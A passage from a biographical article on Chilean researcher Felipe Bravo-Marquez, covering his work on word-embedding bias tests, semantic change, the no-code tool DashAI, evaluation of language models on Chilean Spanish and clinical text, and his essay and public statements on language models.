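WEFE users can supply their own words to match a query to an application, as Katô and Miyao did. The rankings in the 2020 paper were based on general word lists, however, so they shouldn't guide the choice of an embedding for a particular application.

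### Large language models

WEFE works on static embeddings, which give each word a single vector. A large language model computes a new vector for a word each time it appears, based on the words around it, so "nurse" has no single vector to test. Companies also often keep their models' internal vectors private. Badilla and colleagues planned to extend WEFE to vectors that depend on context, but in September 2026 Zhang, Larionov and colleagues still described it in *FairLMs* as a tool for static embeddings.

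WEFE's word lists and common interface carry over to language models better than its formulas do. In Zhang and colleagues' library for language models, one set of word lists can serve both WEAT and SEAT, a version of WEAT that puts the words into sentences. *FairLangProc* (2025), which describes another library, explains that users must also specify how to extract the vectors from the model. This choice, which static embeddings don't require, makes results harder to compare.

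In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames by examining their answers rather than their internal vectors. When the models had to guess a person's background from a surname, seven clearly linked upper-class surnames with high status more than common ones. The models then assessed invented candidates for jobs, university places, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed. In five models the difference between upper-class and common surnames was negligible, and none of the others consistently preferred upper-class names. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but its decisions barely changed with the name.

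Other research has found a closer link. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) reports that biases in a pre-trained model can carry over to the tasks people give it, though *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) describes the earlier evidence as mixed. Finding out whether a language model treats applicants fairly therefore requires testing its decisions, while a WEFE-style test can help show what associations the model has learned.

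### Words that change

In 2021 and 2022 Bravo-Marquez gave a talk called "Tackling Fairness, Change and Polysemy in Word Embeddings" at several institutions, including Imperial College London. The part on fairness covered WEFE. Polysemy means that a word has several senses, such as "bank" for a lender and for the side of a river. An ordinary embedding blends these senses into one vector. PolyLM (2021), by Alan Ansell, Bravo-Marquez and Pfahringer, learns a separate vector for each sense. It treats the probability of a word appearing in a sentence as the sum of the probabilities of its senses, and learns to favour the sense that fits best.

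Bravo-Marquez organised LSCDiscovery, a 2022 competition on changes in the meaning of Spanish words, with his doctoral student Frank Zamora-Reina and the researcher Dominik Schlechtweg. Competing programs compared texts from two periods, first to rank words by how much their meaning had changed and then to identify which had gained or lost a sense. Six teams entered the first part and seven the second.

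He and his master's student Gabriel Iturra-Bocaz wrote RiverText (2023), a Python library for embeddings that update as new text arrives. An ordinary embedding has no vector for a hashtag coined after it was trained, but RiverText can learn one from a stream of posts without retraining from scratch. A year earlier, he, Arun Khanchandani and Pfahringer had used word vectors that update in this way to build sentiment lexicons that change over time, which his thesis had left for future work.

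### Collaborators

Bravo-Marquez's most frequent co-authors are his doctoral supervisors, Pfahringer and Frank. Excluding preprints, the computer science bibliography dblp lists eleven papers with Pfahringer and nine with Frank up to 2023. It also lists eight with Juan Velásquez, an industrial engineer at the University of Chile, mostly on plagiarism detection and tourism reviews, and seven with Bárbara Poblete, on social media. Mohammad, Marcelo Mendoza and Edison Marrese-Taylor have five each. ANID's co-author counts cover only researchers registered in Chile, so they omit the Waikato group, and they include only one joint paper with Velásquez. Since 2021 Bravo-Marquez has also published with Jocelyn Dunstan, including work on clinical text. Many of his other recent co-authors are current or former students, and some have become long-term colleagues. Marrese-Taylor, for example, later co-supervised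 a master's student with him.

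## What does he work on now, and what has he said about AI?

Since 2024, Bravo-Marquez has worked mainly on large language models and on DashAI, an open-source program for training and testing machine-learning models without writing code. He explained language models to the University of Chile's linguists in 2024 and ran a workshop on them at a Ministry of Finance meeting in 2025. His students do much of the work, and ANID lists seven master's students who finished under him in 2025. He has also continued some of his older research. One recent paper deals with labelling word senses in texts from different periods, the subject of the LSCDiscovery competition, and another compares offensive language on Twitter and WhatsApp during Chile's 2021 presidential campaign.

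### DashAI

DashAI lets users build models from raw data through a visual interface. Suppose a clinic has a spreadsheet of past attendance and wants to predict which patients will miss their appointments. According to the program's page on SourceForge, a site that distributes open-source software, DashAI can summarise the data, find missing values, train several models and compare them on 17 metrics. Having several metrics matters because, if 90% of patients turn up, a model that always predicts attendance is right 90% of the time but never finds a missed appointment.

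DashAI can also show why a model made a prediction, using SHAP values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the pieces of information behind it. Say the clinic's model gives an average patient a 10% chance of missing an appointment and gives one particular patient 45%. That patient has missed appointments before and lives far away. With only the first fact, the model would say 30%, and with only the second, 15%. SHAP adds the facts in every possible order and averages the effect of each:

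Missed before = [(30 − 10) + (45 − 15)] ÷ 2 = 25 points

Lives far away = [(15 − 10) + (45 − 30)] ÷ 2 = 10 points

Together they account for the whole difference between 10% and 45%. These values explain the model's behaviour, but patients may stay away for other reasons.

A no-code program doesn't protect its users from statistical mistakes. If the clinic's spreadsheet includes a column that staff fill in after the appointment, such as the fee paid, the models will look almost perfect but be useless for prediction. Someone who can't program can now also ask a language model to write the code, but DashAI has the advantage that the user can see and undo every step. It also runs on the user's own computer, so the clinic wouldn't have to send patient records to an outside company.

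Bravo-Marquez leads the project with Claudia López, who studies how people understand and use AI. In her ANID researcher profile, *Claudia Andrea López Moncada*, she connects running the program locally with "technological sovereignty", meaning that people and organisations keep control of their information. López is also a principal researcher at CENIA, which supports DashAI. She moved from Federico Santa María Technical University to the University of Chile in 2026.

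Students have built important parts of DashAI. *Diseño e implementación de interfaz de usuario para software de inteligencia artificial* (2023) covers its graphical interface and describes DashAI as part of OpenCENIA, an open-source software initiative. *Desacoplamiento de datos y experimentos en el software DashAI* (2024) separates datasets from experiments, which should make it easier to run several experiments on the same data. *Módulo de procesamiento de datos en DashAI* (2024) covers data preparation, with a focus on smaller organisations that lack money or expertise. *Diseño e implementación de un módulo de explicabilidad para DashAI* (2024) adds tools for explaining models, on the grounds that existing methods often require specialist knowledge and are hard to fit into ordinary work.

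In 2022 Bravo-Marquez said he had applied to FONDEF, a public Chilean fund for applied research, for a grant to develop DashAI. He applied with López, Iván Sipirán and Andrés Carvallo of CENIA, and was to be the director. The project now has a FONDEF grant for 2025–2027.

Bravo-Marquez is very probably the grant's director, as he had planned in 2022. One public record of the grant, ANID's *Dashai* (2025), lists an "alternate director" without giving a name. This is almost certainly López, who describes herself as co-lead and Bravo-Marquez as the leader. Her profile also lists the project under exactly the same title as the record, including the unusual spelling "Dashai", while his uses "DashAI".

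### Testing language models on Chilean Spanish

Chilean Spanish is difficult for language models because it makes up little of their training text. It has many words of its own and distinctive verb endings, as in "cachái", roughly "you get it". *It's the same but not the same* (2025), an independent study, tested how well language models distinguish varieties of Spanish and included 30 questions on the Chilean variety. Judging by its percentages, 20 were on grammar and 10 on vocabulary. The vocabulary included "weón", a familiar word for a friend, and "bombilla", a drinking straw.

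OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 24 of the 30 questions correctly, with only one mistake in vocabulary. Three versions of Meta's Llama each got eight of the ten vocabulary questions wrong. Even GPT-4o missed five of the 20 grammar questions. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would perform, but they show how uneven performance can be.

A master's thesis at the University of Chile, *Adaptación de LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), looks for a practical way to run such tests. The university's repository names Bravo-Marquez in the thesis record but mixes up the author and adviser fields. He was almost certainly the supervisor, since the thesis was for a master's in data science and ANID lists several students he supervised who finished that degree in 2025.

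The thesis has two parts. The first is a set of test material that the student produced semi-automatically and Chilean speakers then checked. The second is a method called LLM-as-a-judge, in which one language model marks another's answers. People can mark open-ended answers well, but they are slow and expensive. A model can mark thousands quickly, but if it handles the dialect poorly, it may reject a natural Chilean sentence or accept one that no Chilean would say.

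The student therefore compared the model's judgements with those of native speakers. A simple percentage of agreement can be misleading in comparisons like this. Suppose speakers find 80% of the answers acceptable and the judge accepts all of them. The two agree 80% of the time, although the judge has detected nothing. Kappa, the measure Bravo-Marquez used in his doctoral research, corrects for this:

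kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Here both kinds of agreement are 0.8, so kappa is 0.

The Chilean speakers' checks succeeded for 87% of the test material. This figure measures the quality of the test, not how well any model understands Chilean Spanish. The thesis describes the judge's results as promising and consistent with the speakers' perceptions, and gives guidelines for when the method works. This supports using a model to mark large numbers of answers while people continue to check a sample.

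### Clinical text and model drift

Clinical notes raise a similar problem, because doctors write in a specialised language full of abbreviations. The notes are also confidential, so researchers can't collect them from the web. Bravo-Marquez works on them with Jocelyn Dunstan, now at the Catholic University, and since 2022 they have jointly supervised Fabián Villena's doctorate. One of Bravo-Marquez's recent papers gives recommendations for language processing in clinical settings where access to data is restricted.

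Labelling is another obstacle, because doing it correctly takes medical knowledge. In their article on natural language processing, Bravo-Marquez and Dunstan describe the first labelled collection of Chilean clinical texts, which researchers created to train programs that find diseases, medicines and other key terms. These terms often overlap. "Cáncer de pulmón" (lung cancer) is a disease, but "pulmón" is also a part of the body, and a program that gives each word only one label can't record both. One solution is to train a separate model for each kind of term, so that one marks the whole phrase as a disease and another marks "pulmón" as a body part. Bravo-Marquez has co-written papers on such nested terms, including one on clinical referrals in Spanish, the notes doctors write to send patients to specialists.

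He also has a project on mutual information and model drift. A model drifts when its predictions get worse because the world has changed since its training. The sentiment classifiers in his thesis had this problem whenever Twitter users invented new expressions. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reveals about another. It is the average, over all combinations, of the pointwise mutual information behind PMI-SO, the word score in his thesis:

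I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) × log₂ [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) × p(y))]

ANID records only the project's title, but an example can show the general idea. A model might predict whether deliveries will be late, with half of the deliveries in the morning and half in the evening. At first, its error rate is 10% in both periods, so knowing the time of day doesn't help predict whether the model is wrong, and the mutual information between the time of day and the model's errors is 0. If a new evening traffic rule then raises the error rate for evening deliveries to 50%, the mutual information rises to about 0.15 bits, a sign that the model doesn't account for something connected with the time of day.

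Counting errors would also reveal this change, but mutual information helps locate the problem. It still requires checking whether each prediction was right, and it can miss a change that makes the model equally worse on every kind of input.

### His essay on language models

Bravo-Marquez became more enthusiastic about language models as the technology improved. In their article, written when GPT-3 was among the newest models, he and Dunstan wrote that chatbots fell far short of expectations and that it wasn't even clear how to evaluate them. A year or so later, in a 2022 interview about search engines reported by CENIA, he used the example query "Chileno visa para Estados Unidos". Older search engines picked out the keywords and ignored "para" ("for"), the word that shows which country's visa the person wants. He said AI models "really are able to understand all the words".

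His fullest account is the essay on the history of language models in Bits de Ciencia's *Inteligencia artificial generativa* (2023). He argues that ChatGPT was the product of decades of gradual progress, and had little to do with luck. A language model gives every possible sentence a probability, so "the dog barks" should score higher than a random string of words. The simplest useful version, a bigram model, looks only at the previous word:

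P(barks | dog) = number of times "dog barks" appears ÷ number of times "dog" appears

If "dog" appears 200 times in the training text and "barks" follows it 10 times, the probability is 0.05. Such a model can't capture the similarity between "after eating cereal" and "after having oats for breakfast", because they share almost no words. Word embeddings solved that problem, but long passages remained difficult. He gives an autobiographical example: a man called Felipe was born in Chile, did his postgraduate studies in New Zealand and speaks fluent English, but his mother tongue is still... To predict "Spanish", the model has to use information from the beginning of the passage. Recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a running memory, could do this better. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, processes the words in parallel, which made it practical to train much larger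 models.

Bravo-Marquez says that predicting words teaches a model so much because a good prediction often requires other knowledge. Completing "tie the laces of your..." takes some knowledge of shoes, and completing "Columbus discovered..." takes some knowledge of history. He calls the result revolutionary because one model could now do many tasks from written instructions, without separate training for each. But he leaves open whether models really learn from the examples in a prompt or whether their training text already contained similar tasks.

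He is clear that predicting words is not enough to make a useful assistant. Such a model can give vague, irrelevant or hateful answers. The remedy he describes is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he presents as a way to align answers with what the user intends. People rate answers for qualities such as truthfulness and safety, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. The language model then learns to produce answers with high predicted ratings, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. In its usual form, each answer counts for

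predicted rating − β × ln(new probability of the answer ÷ original probability)

where β sets the size of the penalty. With β at 0.5, an answer rated 3 that has become eight times more likely counts for 3 − 0.5 × ln 8, or 1.96. One rated 2.5 whose probability hasn't changed counts for 2.5. The penalty discourages the model from chasing high ratings with strange text. Bravo-Marquez's own reservation is about money, because the method requires a company to hire large numbers of people.

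Cost is a recurring concern in his writing. He and Dunstan had already warned that only a few organisations could afford to build the largest models, and in the essay he lists monopoly as a risk. He discusses open alternatives at length, especially the models that university researchers adapted from Meta's LLaMA after its weights leaked in 2023. One technique he mentions, LoRA, greatly reduces the work of adapting a model. A 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA leaves them fixed and learns two smaller tables whose product is added to the original. If these are 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, there are only 65,536 numbers to learn, 256 times fewer. Bravo-Marquez also co-authored a paper on ALBETO and DistilBETO, two lightweight language models for Spanish.

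The other risks on his list are false information, prejudice, copyright infringement, answers that nobody can explain and the carbon emissions from training. He attributes these concerns to scientists and civil society and gives each only a sentence or two. Early in the essay he says he won't go into the debates about misinformation, mental health, education or the replacement of human work. He thought the listed risks worth mentioning in 2023, but the essay doesn't show how serious he considers each one. He also predicted that programs called agents would use language models to buy tickets, invest money and book medical appointments, and agents now do this kind of work.

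### Press interviews and public positions

Chilean journalists have interviewed Bravo-Marquez several times about AI. *El Mercurio*, a national newspaper, interviewed him in April 2023 for an article on fears about discrimination, job losses and disinformation. It interviewed him again in April 2025 for an article on AI's potential risks, and in July 2025 for one on "cognitive debt", the hidden downside of letting AI do one's tasks. In December 2025, the fact-checking site MalaEspina Check interviewed him for an article on ChatGPT and the environment.

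He has no known public statements on catastrophic risk, AI regulation, or alignment in the broader sense of keeping powerful AI systems under human control.

In April 2026 he was the first signatory of an open letter to the candidates for rector of the University of Chile, Comunidad Académica Interdisciplinaria's *Carta abierta a las candidaturas a la rectoría* (2026), which IDIA hosts on its website. The signatories asked the candidates for programmes that address the challenges the letter raises. They also argued that rigorous debate at the university depends on a range of views, from more optimistic to more critical. Academics and staff from several faculties signed the letter, so it doesn't show where in that range Bravo-Marquez's own views fall.
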